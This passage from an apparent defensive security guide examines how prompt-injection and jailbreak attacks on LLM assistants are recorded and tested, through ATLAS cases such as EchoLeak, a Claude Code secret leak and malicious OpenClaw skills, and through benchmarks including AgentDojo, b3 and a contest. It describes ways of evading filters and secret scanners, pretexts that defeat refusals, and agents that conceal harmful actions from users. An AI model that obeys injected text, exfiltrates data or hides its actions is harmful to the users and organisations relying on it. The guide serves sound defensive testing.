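
Monthly releases shorten the delay between an attack and its appearance in ATLAS, but they don't change who carries out the attacks MITRE hears about. The highest-numbered case in the July data is a research exercise.

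### From case studies to emulation

Secure AI also worked on ways to carry out the recorded attacks in tests. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the team wrote guidance and designed playbooks, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code uses Ansible, which automates computer setup, and lets testers choose which model to attack. MITRE planned to publish the code on GitHub and use new plugins to connect it to Caldera, its tool for automated adversary emulation.

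If the shop could run such a playbook against several backbone models, it could compare how each responds to the same attack. It would still have to add its own refund tool, refund ceiling and filters to the test environment to learn whether the fraudster would get any money.

The chatbot playbooks do not seem to have been released yet. On 22 August 2026, the projects at the top of MITRE's *ATLAS* page on GitHub included no emulation code, though the page did list an agent that answers questions about the knowledge base, which the May announcement had also promised. Sundar (2026) had promised emulation tools and simulated environments to run them in as part of the centre's plan for the year, *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*.

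MITRE released two earlier Caldera plugins for AI systems, Arsenal and Almanac, in early 2023. They provided implementations of ATLAS techniques and adversary profiles. As of a November 2024 check, the Ecosyste.ms index entry *mitre-atlas/arsenal* listed Arsenal's last code change as August 2023. That version predates most of the agent techniques in ATLAS, so the new code will need regular updates to keep up with monthly releases.

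In the meantime, a tester can use commercial and open-source tools that sort their tests by ATLAS tactic, though this sorting doesn't make the tests emulation. In ATLAS, the tactic of resource development covers an attacker who acquires accounts, infrastructure or other means for a later attack. For this tactic, Promptfoo checks that a model refuses requests about cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. The shop would learn from such a test whether its model refuses these kinds of misuse, but not how a fraudster would obtain extra customer accounts.

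Two related projects may eventually help more with the refund fraudster. Attack Flow is a language for recording how attackers combine techniques, including how they recover from failure. A fourth version appeared after the May announcement, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*. The centre's Fight Fraud Framework describes how people commit financial fraud. Sundar writes that the centre wants to extend its fraud research to retail, which would bring it close to the shop's problem. However, fraudsters who have deceived bank staff may behave differently towards a chatbot.

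### EchoLeak: data theft by email

A well-documented case such as EchoLeak can provide much of an attacker profile. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's internal files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider with no account could extract data by sending one email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the recipient did not have to open a link or approve anything.

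The email had to get past several defences in turn, including a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions and a filter that removed links that could carry data out. The researchers found a gap in each defence and combined them to get through. Testing the classifier alone would have revealed one weakness but not whether anyone could steal a file.

The programmer Simon Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He attributes them to three combined features he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The shop assistant has all three if it can look up orders, reads email from strangers and writes replies. Removing any one of them would stop this kind of theft but make the assistant much less useful.

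Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public in June. According to *EchoLeak and Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an article by the security vendor Sentra, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and confirmed that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Microsoft's statement is better evidence than a lack of complaints because the company runs the service and could presumably search its records for signs of the attack. However, those records might not have revealed a theft designed to look like normal activity.

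Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type. "Real-world" here means that many companies were using the product; the attackers were researchers. A tester can learn from the case what a capable outsider could have done, but not whether criminals were interested.

The shop could base a test on EchoLeak without copying the email. Testers would put an invented customer in a copy of the order database, send the assistant hostile emails with all the usual filters running, and check whether any of the invented details reached an outside address. The test would keep the attacker's access and goal, but the method would have to change because the shop's filters differ from Microsoft's.

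### A coding agent that revealed secrets

In the newest exercise in the July data, Microsoft's Defender security researchers targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while it ran automatically inside software projects on GitHub. They got the agent to reveal secrets, such as credentials, from the environment in which it ran. The model would normally refuse to print a secret, and GitHub scans for text that looks like one. The researchers got past both safeguards by having the agent disguise its output in a way they could reverse.

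Microsoft told Anthropic about the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May. The fix blocks the agent from reading certain sensitive system files, so a fooled model has less to reveal. This fits OWASP's advice to build software that stays safe when somebody fools the model. But according to ATLAS, Microsoft identified other channels through which data could leave, depending on how a project had configured the agent, so project owners would still need to check their configurations.

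### OpenClaw: researchers and criminals at the same target

The records on OpenClaw describe researchers and criminals who attacked the same product within weeks of each other. MITRE's February report covers four attacks, all by researchers:

- One researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and used them to reach credentials for connected applications.
- Others hid a hostile prompt in a skill, a small add-on that users download from a shared registry. Running the skill could let an attacker execute code on the user's computer.
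- A third attack needed only one click on a link. It changed the agent's settings so that the agent no longer asked for confirmation, then took over the computer.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to inject instructions that stayed in the agent's later prompts, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands.

The people behind the poisoned skill also exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. That count does not show how many people ran the skill, and it may also be unreliable because it comes from the registry whose trust signals the demonstration manipulated.

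Criminals used the registry too. Conscia, an IT services company, reports that a campaign named ClawHavoc placed 341 malicious skills there, about 12% of the total. Most delivered Atomic macOS Stealer, which steals data from Macs. Trellix, a security company, describes a similar operation that spread a different stealer. It showed users a message about a technical problem and offered a "fix", which was to run a command or install a fake companion tool.

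Both attacks used the same route, but the researchers' skill fooled the agent, while the operation Trellix describes fooled the user. A red team that emulated only the researchers' demonstration would focus on the model and miss a trick that criminals were using. Trellix also reports that threat actors targeted the model, using emails and documents to inject instructions into OpenClaw.

The criminal campaigns caused harm, but how much is unclear. FDD (2026), a US think tank, told the government in a public comment that anyone who downloaded the malicious skills had their system compromised. That seems too strong for the operation Trellix describes, because the user also had to run the command or install the fake tool.

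The table compares three of these attackers. Their goals and access come fairly directly from the accounts, while most of the knowledge, resources and constraints are inferences from how each attack worked.

| | EchoLeak | Claude Code on GitHub | Malicious OpenClaw skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A company's internal files | Secrets in the agent's environment | Data on users' computers |
| Access | Email to an employee | Influence over what the agent reads or does in a project | A shared registry of add-ons |
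| Knowledge | How Copilot's filters treat suspicious text and links | Where secrets are stored and how scanners recognise them | How users install add-ons and respond to error messages |
| Resources | Specialist skill | A professional research team | Existing malware and hundreds of uploads |
| Constraints | One email had to pass every filter | The output had to look harmless | Users had to install the skill, and sometimes run a command |
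| Who did it | Researchers | Researchers | Criminals |
| Harm | None known | None reported | Compromised computers, number unknown |

The two research attacks required detailed knowledge of a particular product, while the criminals used existing malware at scale. Three cases can't establish a general pattern, but they give the shop a reason not to model every attacker on a security researcher. Someone who wants £20 refunds is more likely to repeat a simple story across many accounts than to spend weeks studying the assistant's filters.

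### What model providers record about attackers

AI companies can also draw evidence from how banned customers used their models. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reproduces a summary of Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched the accounts' behaviour to ATT&CK techniques.

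These people misused a model rather than attacking an LLM application. Most of them, 560 accounts or 67.3%, used AI to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered. Over the year, Anthropic saw less use of AI for phishing and more for work inside compromised systems, such as finding valid accounts.

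The finding most relevant to the shop is that the least skilled actors used about 16 different techniques on average, while the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic concludes that the number of techniques is no longer a good indicator of an actor's ability, because a model can supply the technical knowledge. The profile of the refund fraudster with "little technical skill" therefore needs some revision, since a fraudster with a chatbot subscription might now be able to alter photos or automate conversations without another person's help. However, the study does not show how well the least skilled actors carried out these techniques, and the count includes failed attempts.

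Anthropic also rated 33% of actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic caught and could analyse in detail. The share would rise even with no change in attackers if Anthropic's investigators got better at tracing complex operations or spent more time on them.

MITRE is also adding AI-assisted attacks to ATT&CK. The October 2026 release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. ATLAS is the place to start for attacks on chatbots, but ATT&CK may be a better guide to what an attacker using an AI model can do to an organization's other computers.

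### The pretexts that attackers use

Several common jailbreak strategies listed in MITRE ATLAS resemble ways of influencing people. To get past a model's refusals, attackers can invent a respectable reason for a request, for example by posing as security researchers when asking for malware. They can also set the request in fiction, claim that their task requires the model to comply, or build trust with harmless requests before gradually moving to forbidden ones.

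MITRE labels jailbreaking as Realized, which means a threat actor has used it in at least one real incident. This supports including pretexts in a simulation, but only weakly, because the entry also covers encoded text, automated searches for effective prompts and changes to a model's internal parameters. The label therefore doesn't show which pretexts real attackers prefer, or whether a particular incident involved one.

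The fake repair message in the OpenClaw campaign, which was aimed at people, is a more specific record of a pretext. Attacks between agents may also involve false authority. FDD cites analysts who found deployed agents injecting instructions into other agents, with aims that included establishing such authority and running financial schemes. These reports show that deception happens around LLM applications outside the laboratory. They do not include success rates, which persuasion experiments on models can measure under controlled conditions.

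Evidence that posing as a security researcher works does not show that posing as a manager from head office would work against the shop, because safety training guards against the fake researcher, while the shop relies on its refund rules to stop the fake manager.

### What incident records leave out

An attack reaches the public record only if it succeeds or attracts attention, somebody notices it and somebody reports it. For successful attacks, the expected number of records is:

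records = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone detects × share that someone reports

Two types of assistant can have the same number of recorded incidents but face different risks. Suppose attackers try 10,000 times against one type and 1% of the attempts succeed. If companies detect 20% of the successes and report 10% of those, the result is two records. Now suppose attackers try only 100 times against another type, but 10% succeed, and companies detect 40% of the successes and report half of those. The result is also two records, even though the second type is ten times as easy to attack per attempt and the first suffers ten times as many successful attacks.

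This formula does not fit researchers' demonstrations, because the researchers choose the target and report their own success. Even if we exclude the demonstrations, we cannot get the base rate (the share of conversations or emails that contain an attack) from the records. The estimate that about 1% of résumés carry hidden instructions is more useful here because it has a denominator. But it applies to job applications, where every applicant has a motive and trying takes almost no effort.

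Detection also affects which attackers appear in the record. Clumsy attackers leave traces, so an emulation plan built from detected crimes may underestimate careful attackers. A plan based on research demonstrations is instead biased towards attacks inventive enough to publish. A refund fraudster who repeats a hard-luck story may be missing from both kinds of plan, because the shop's staff would treat the claim as a customer-service matter and researchers would not write a paper about it.

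Even the case studies rarely record failed attempts. In the first ATLAS case, researchers attacked a system that detects malicious network traffic and adjusted their samples until one got through, but the description of that step doesn't give the number of tries. The ATLAS entry on jailbreaks also describes attackers revising their prompts until they succeed. An emulation team needs the number of tries to judge the threat. If an attack takes 200 attempts and a shop closes an account after five failures, the attacker needs 40 accounts.

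Records of past attacks also lag behind new techniques. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026) describes an open catalogue that Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian built to try to fill this gap. PR3TACK lists plausible techniques that nobody has yet observed in the wild. Contributors have to argue that a technique is feasible, and submissions with working code get the highest priority. The project's materials also point to harmful methods that ATT&CK did not include, such as a ransomware group's tactic of shutting down all of a victim's virtual machines.

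One of PR3TACK's categories covers attacks on the judgment of security analysts, such as getting them used to false alarms. A fraudster could try something similar on the shop's staff by sending dozens of odd but harmless claims before a dishonest one. The shop can test this attack even if no case in ATLAS contains it. But PR3TACK is at version 0.1, and a catalogue of imagined attacks gives even less information about how often attacks happen than a catalogue of real ones.

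The shop can estimate its own base rate more directly. It could log failed tool calls and refused refunds, which public databases rarely contain, and have staff read a random sample of conversations for attacks that the filters missed. If they read 1,000 conversations and find no attempted attacks, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, by a standard approximation. For a shop with 200,000 conversations a year, that could still mean up to 600 attempts, plus any that staff failed to recognise.

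## Benchmarks that replay a fixed set of attacks

Public records of attacks rarely include the failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. A benchmark can provide one because its designers choose the number of attacks and the targets. The simplest benchmarks replay the same attacks, called a static attack set, against every target.

### What such a benchmark contains

A version for the shop would have these parts:

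- A mock application: a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a refund tool that moves no real money.
- A legitimate task, such as answering a customer who asks where a parcel is.
- A place where the attacker can write, for example the body of an email that the assistant reads during the task.
- A target action, which is what the attacker wants to happen. Here it could be an email that sends another customer's address to an outsider.
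- A judge, meaning the rule, program or model that decides whether the attack succeeded.

The legitimate task gives the assistant a reason to open the email. It also shows whether the assistant still does its job, since an assistant that ignores all email would resist every email attack but be useless to the shop. Many benchmarks therefore report utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, alongside the attack success rate.

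Authors often create test cases by pairing every task with every target action. Twenty tasks and nine target actions give 180 cases, but those cases cover only nine attacker goals.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. Each request makes the agent fetch text that an outsider could have edited, such as a product review or a shared note. Thirty of the instructions are for direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and 32 are for stealing data and emailing it to the attacker.

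The test begins with the attack already in a tool's result, on the assumption that the agent made the right call to get it. A program then reads the agent's next tool calls from its output. In the theft cases, GPT-4 invents the stolen data so that the test can continue, and the attack succeeds only if the agent then sends the data on.

An agent based on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases. Adding a fixed sentence that demanded priority for that instruction raised the rate to 47%, but lowered Claude 2's rate from 11.4% to 3.4%. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, later ran InjecAgent on GPT-4o, where the plain attacks worked 8.3% of the time and the attacks reinforced with the added sentence 3.8%. They suspect that the reinforced attacks look too obviously malicious. So a falling score on old attacks doesn't show that new attackers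 are failing more often.

These rates leave out invalid replies, such as those in the wrong format. If an agent gave 60 invalid replies to 100 attacks and obeyed ten of the others, its rate would be 25% by this rule but 10% if all attacks were counted. Zhan and colleagues calculated both versions because some models produced many invalid replies.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four working environments: an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The agent must decide which tools to call, and its actions change the stored data. After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which gave 629 cases.

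The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector cut this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can distinguish inability from resistance by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If an agent can't transfer money when its own user asks, its failure to transfer money to an attacker isn't evidence of resistance.

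Debenedetti and colleagues considered static attack sets unsatisfactory and intended others to add new attacks to AgentDojo. Researchers still use it widely. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it.

### Faults in the test itself

A benchmark's results can partly reflect how it was built. Agent Security Bench, a 2025 benchmark that covers several kinds of agent and attack, counts an attack as successful when the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark adds these tools to the agent's selection at each step, even when the agent has not chosen them. When they let GPT-4o choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9%.

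They also found faults in AgentDojo. In several tasks, the attack text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it had to pay, so no agent could complete the task. In another, the check required exactly one new message in a colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right message plus an extra one failed. Fixing such faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%. A shop comparing defences on the original version might have blamed one for failures the benchmark caused.

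### Newer benchmarks and current scores

WASP (2025) puts injections into realistic web tasks. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), it distinguishes partial progress toward the attacker's goal from completion of that goal. If the shop assistant opened the wrong customer's order but never sent the details to anyone, the attacker would have made partial progress without completing the goal.

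*AgentDyn* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's structure but uses open-ended tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), it has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in three suites, one of them about shopping. *AutoDojo* also cites a result in which CaMeL, a defence that restricts an agent's actions with policies written for each kind of task, reduced attack success on AgentDyn to zero for every model, but utility was also zero.

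Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MetaPI* that security benchmarks can't keep up with benchmarks of ordinary ability, so they convert ability benchmarks into security tests. They produced 183 attacks from AppWorld (personal assistants), VitaBench (customer-service agents) and Terminal-Bench (agents that use a command line). Against deepseek-v4-flash with no added defence, the attacks succeeded 50% of the time on AppWorld, 46% on VitaBench and 44% on Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld, they succeeded less often against gpt-5.6-luna, claude-sonnet-5 and kimi-k3, but still more than 20% of the time against each.

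A second model revised each of these attacks for up to 12 rounds, so they were not a static set, and the attacker may know which defences the agent has. The high rates are therefore compatible with the low rates Ye and colleagues measured for standard injections. Recent models seem to resist familiar wording much better than wording tuned to them.

Wang and colleagues also ask what the writer of a text has a right to influence. A bystander, such as the sender of an unrelated email, has no role in the task, so any attempt they make to direct the agent counts as an attack. A participant supplies information that the task needs. For example, a job applicant may describe their qualifications but may not tell the agent to hire them or claim that the personnel department has approved them.

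This rule would exclude the refund fraudster's simplest lie if applied to the shop's inbox. Customers are entitled to report that a lamp arrived broken, so the rule would treat a false report as bad data, not as an injection. It would treat an email claiming that head office had approved the refund as an attack. The rule gives a clear definition of injection, but the fraudster can make money from either lie.

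### Threat snapshots

Bazinska and colleagues avoid the work of building a complete mock application by testing the backbone model at a single step. Their benchmark, b3 ("backbone breaker benchmark"), consists of threat snapshots. Each snapshot contains the model's context at one step, a function that inserts the attack, and a function that scores the output from 0 to 1.

For the shop, the context could be the system prompt, the list of tools, a customer's question and an email with a gap in it. The insertion function would fill the gap with the attack, and the scoring function would compare the model's tool call with the one the attacker wanted.

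The authors classify each attack by its vector (how it arrives), its objective and its task type. The vector is direct or indirect, as with prompt injection, and the indirect kind includes attacks in stored memories and in the descriptions of tools. The task type depends on the vector and on which part of the model's output the attack affects:

| | Affects the message | Affects the tool call | Can affect both |
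|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct instruction override | Direct tool invocation | Direct context extraction |
| Indirect | Indirect instruction override | Indirect tool invocation | Denial of AI service |

The benchmark's ten applications cover all six objectives in the authors' list. Four concern data exfiltration, and two concern content injection, such as a phishing link in a travel plan. The other four objectives have one application each: manipulating a decision (a favourable report on a dubious company), denial of service (a chatbot that talks only about Winnie the Pooh), system and tool compromise (an email in the chief executive's name) and bypassing content policy (a mental-health chatbot that swears).

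The shop's three attackers fit into this grid as follows.

| | Refund fraudster | Outsider who plants text in an email | Rival shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Direct | Indirect | Direct |
| Objective | System and tool compromise | Data exfiltration | Data exfiltration |
| Task type | Direct tool invocation | Indirect tool invocation | Direct context extraction |
| Closest application in b3 | Company messenger that sends the false email | Legal assistant that emails witness details to an outsider | Cycling coach with a confidential system prompt |

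The fraudster fits least well, because a £20 refund for an intact lamp requires the same tool call as one for a broken lamp. The scoring function therefore can't determine from the output whether the attack worked. The tester would have to decide in advance that the lamp was intact and that the evidence in the context didn't justify a refund. One of b3's applications is a shopping agent that can give refunds, but the attacker there only wants a list of the agent's tools.

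### How b3 got its attacks and its scores

Each application has three levels of defence. The first has a system prompt with minimal security rules. The second has a stricter prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless data around the attack. The third keeps the first level's prompt and also uses the same model as a judge to catch attacks.

To get the attacks, Bazinska and colleagues recruited 947 people to play a hacking game against the applications, each facing one of seven backbone models. The players wrote 194,331 unique attacks, and 10,935 of them (5.6%) reached the pass mark. They then replayed these successful attacks against all seven models and kept the seven strongest for each application and level.

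b3 scores models with only 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the paper's headline total. These attacks score 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the published ones. The authors withheld the strongest attacks to limit misuse and to make it harder for developers to tune models to the benchmark, so anyone who downloads the public set is testing with much weaker attacks.

The authors ran all 21 attacks for an application at each of its levels, five times each. This gives 21 × 30 × 5 = 3,150 outputs per model, and the vulnerability score is an average:

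vulnerability = mean over snapshots of [mean over attacks of (mean score over five runs)]

Outputs can receive partial credit, so a vulnerability of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of attacks succeed. For the legal assistant, half the score depends on the email's recipient address and half on its content. An empty email to the attacker would score 0.5, although the attacker would learn nothing from it.

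### What b3 found

Of the 34 models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, both with reasoning enabled, meaning that they generated intermediate text to work through the input before answering. Enabling reasoning made most models more secure. The exceptions were two very small models, gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-5-nano, which became less secure.

This comparison is fairly well controlled, because the same model faces the same attacks with and without reasoning. The result contradicts the conclusion Zou and colleagues drew from a public contest in 2025. One possible reason is that contest attackers can adjust to a reasoning model, while b3's attacks stay the same. If so, reasoning protects against attacks written for another model but does less against a persistent attacker.

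Model size did not correlate with security. Within a model family, larger versions without reasoning were no more secure than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. With reasoning, security improved modestly with size, mostly between the tiny and small versions. The shop therefore can't assume that paying for a larger model will make its assistant safer.

More capable models tended to be more secure in b3, whereas AgentDojo found the opposite in 2024. Both the models and the test were different. An AgentDojo attack may require the agent to carry out many steps correctly, so a weak model can be safe because it fails to complete them, while a b3 attack needs only a single output. However, the two most capable models in b3, gpt-5.1 and kimi-k2-thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security.

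Models available only through a company's service generally do better than models anyone can download. Bazinska and colleagues warn that these services may include extra filters, so their comparison is partly between complete systems and bare models.

Different rules for selecting attacks from the pool changed the ranking little. In a second check, a model adapted the attacks to ten new applications and then back to the original ones. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order. About one random ranking in ten would match the original at least as closely, so this is weak evidence that the order would hold for a different set of attacks.

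The ranking also changes with the task type. The tool invocation scores matter most for the shop, since a model that rarely leaks its system prompt may still request a refund it shouldn't.

### Splitting a long attack into snapshots

Each snapshot covers one model call, but a real attack can take many messages. Bazinska and colleagues argue that snapshots still capture everything essential. The model keeps no memory between calls, they reason, so a long attack is a chain of snapshots. In their example, an attacker leads a chatbot from a harmless question to a forbidden answer over three turns. Each turn becomes a snapshot whose context includes the earlier turns.

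The argument is right about a single call, because it doesn't matter how the context came about if it is the same. But the authors fill in the chatbot's earlier replies with what a model would be likely to write during a successful attack. A cautious model may never have written those replies, or may have worded them in a way that made the next step harder. The snapshots then test steps from slightly different conversations than that model would have had.

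The paper suggests combining the steps by taking the lowest vulnerability score in the chain, which it calls a lower bound on the compound risk. Suppose the fraudster needs the assistant to agree that the returns policy has exceptions, then accept the lamp as one, then request the refund. If each step works half the time once the previous one has worked, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, which is below the claimed lower bound of 50%.

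The lowest score is therefore an upper limit for one attempt along one route. The authors call it a lower bound because the attacker may have other routes to the same result. Those routes could raise the risk above 12.5%, but not necessarily to 50%. The lowest score would be accurate if the fraudster could repeat the easier steps until they worked.

Even a perfect chain of model calls leaves out the surrounding software, which, unlike the model, has a memory. For example, the shop's software could count a customer's failed attempts and close the account before the third step.

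The benchmark contains only single-step attacks, so it has no results for complete attack chains to compare with the combined scores. According to the b3 paper, a model that is weak against single-step attacks will also be weak against longer ones. But a good b3 score doesn't show that a model can withstand an attack that builds over a conversation, because a model that resists single steps may still fail against a longer sequence.

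### OWASP coverage and reworded attacks

A security vendor may claim that its product covers several of OWASP's ten risks. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested what could support such a claim by building small programs that imitate an LLM application with canned responses and giving them different defences. The refusal filter looks for eight patterns of known attack wording. The budget controls limit reply length and model choice, and allow at most five requests per second. The full version has both, requires a login to see the list of tools, and removes credentials from text.

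An automated scanner sent 17 types of attack, or probes, to each program. It tried many of them in several ways, so one probe could produce several findings, each of which is a response that reveals a weakness. The numbers of findings were the same in all ten runs:

| OWASP category (2025 numbering) | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
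| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage (LLM07) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Maiorano credits the refusal filter with stopping prompt injection and system prompt leakage, and the budget controls with stopping information disclosure and unbounded consumption. But the scanner also reported no prompt injection under the budget controls, which cannot recognise it, because it sent probes so quickly that the limit of five requests per second cut it off. An attacker who typed one message a minute would never reach that limit. Maiorano notes that a company could unknowingly reopen an information leak by later raising the limit for its heavy users.

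He then took a larger set of 60 attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase each one five times. The refusal filter blocked 4 of the 20 original prompt injections (20%) but only 5 of their 100 paraphrases (5%). For system prompt leakage, it blocked 2 of 8 originals (25%) and none of the 40 paraphrases.

The filter's low score on the originals is as important as the drop. It had eliminated all prompt injection findings in the test with 17 probes, but it missed four fifths of the original injections in the larger set. The size of the drop is uncertain because the samples are small and five paraphrases of one attack are not independent tests. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept the attacker's intent.

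The experiment provides no evidence for his conclusion that budget controls withstand paraphrasing, although a limit on requests should work regardless of their wording. Once he slowed the requests enough to stay under the limit, the controls blocked 0% of the originals and 0% of the paraphrases, so paraphrasing could not have lowered the block rate.

Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences. The block rates were identical to the refusal filter's, and he infers that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable in this test. However, he counted an attack as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's stock refusal phrase or the server returned certain error codes, so an attack that Gemini refused in its own words would have counted as unblocked.

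If a vendor says its product covers LLM01, the shop should ask how many attacks the vendor tried, whether anyone reworded them and which defence stopped them. For most other labels, the shop should also ask which edition they come from, because OWASP renumbered the risks in 2026. Maiorano's programs could test only five of the ten categories because they had no training data to poison and no document search to attack.

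### Programs and models as judges

The choice of judge can affect a result as much as the choice of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs as judges because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model judging its output. Bazinska and colleagues avoided model judges in their game because players could have attacked the judge instead of the application.

Programs have trouble scoring free text. To detect a leaked system prompt, b3 measures how many of the prompt's words appear in the output in the right order. If the shop assistant translated its refund rules into French, the rival would learn the rules, but the score would be close to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore use a program to score attacks that have a definite result, such as a particular tool call, and a model to score those where a secret could leak in different words.

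These three papers base their arguments on ways a model judge could fail, not on a measured error rate. The closest published figure comes from a related task, in which Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove injections from text before the agent read it. By their count, the model missed 0.47% of standard attacks and never mistook harmless text for an attack, but they also traced failures on two tasks to the model removing necessary content. When they used attacks increasingly tailored to the defence, 30% succeeded on one AgentDojo suite. A model judge's error rate on standard attacks might be an equally poor guide to how it performs against an attacker who targets the judge.

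Researchers have published the size of some errors made by programs. Faults in AgentDojo's set-up and checks lowered GPT-4o's utility by 11 percentage points. An earlier version of Maiorano's test counted every request that hit the rate limit as a blocked attack, and it reported that the budget controls blocked at least 98% of attacks. The corrected figure is 0%. The earlier version also mistook an apology in a harmless stock reply for a refusal. Such mistakes can at least be found and fixed, because a program repeats them every time.

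Small error rates matter most when attacks rarely succeed:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of successes missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of failures miscounted

If 2% of attacks on the shop succeed, and a judge counts all of them correctly but also counts 3% of the failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.9%. More than half of the reported successes would be false. The shop could estimate this error by having two employees read every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures.

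Judges can also work perfectly and disagree, because they look at different points in the attack. Suppose the attacker wants a £500 refund.

| Benchmark | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| InjecAgent | the agent's next tool call is the refund |
| AgentDojo | the stored data show that the money has moved |
| b3 | the model's output closely matches the refund request that the attacker wanted, with partial credit |
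| MetaPI | the agent requests the refund with the right details, whether or not the software pays it |

If the shop's software blocks refunds above £50, a check like AgentDojo's would record a failed attack, while the others could all record a successful one. The shop needs AgentDojo's kind of check to estimate its losses. The others are more useful for choosing a backbone model, because the refund limit would hide the differences between models in the results of a check like AgentDojo's.

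### The attacker in a fixed set

A static attack set tests every target against the same attacker. The action an attack tries to cause defines the attacker's goal, and the place where the attack text is inserted defines their access. The attacker knows only what the writer of the attack knew at the time and learns nothing from the replies. Their resources are the skill that went into the text and one message per case. The five runs in b3 measure how much a model's output varies, not what a person could achieve with five attempts. Static sets usually leave out constraints on the attacker, such as account closure or log review.

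Because the attacks stay the same, any difference in score comes from the target or from random variation. A static set is therefore good for comparing two backbone models or checking whether a new system prompt has made the assistant worse. Developers can spoil the comparison by training a model on published attacks, which improves its score without necessarily making it resist new ones.

The score is a poor estimate of how often the refund fraudster would succeed. A real fraudster changes the story after a refusal, so a fixed set can underestimate the risk. The shop can close the account after a few failures, so the set can also overestimate it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The shop could make its set more realistic by drawing attacks from its logs of refused refunds and failed tool calls, because at least the wording would come from people who had tried to get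 something out of its assistant.

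## Public contests and attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes its attack based on the target's responses or defences. Researchers study such attackers by offering the public prize money to break test systems and by writing programs that revise their own attacks. The game behind b3 also recruited the public, but b3 itself only replays the attacks that players wrote.

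### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public contests on its website. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent uses tools such as those of a shop or a bank. In 15 it works on software, and in 8 it operates a computer through the screen. Each scenario begins partway through an ordinary task, and the contestant writes part of something the agent is about to read. In one, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The contestant controls the text of an older review, and wins if the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user that the five-star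 review went through.

As that example shows, an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful action and its final reply hides this from the user. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because most users read only the reply, and the full record of an agent's actions is too long for them to check. A program judged the action. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to exceed 7. Only 32 scenarios used both judges, while seven checked only the action and two checked only the reply.

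The model judge was harder to attack directly because it never received the contestant's text. However, it did receive the agent's reply, which contestants could still try to dictate.

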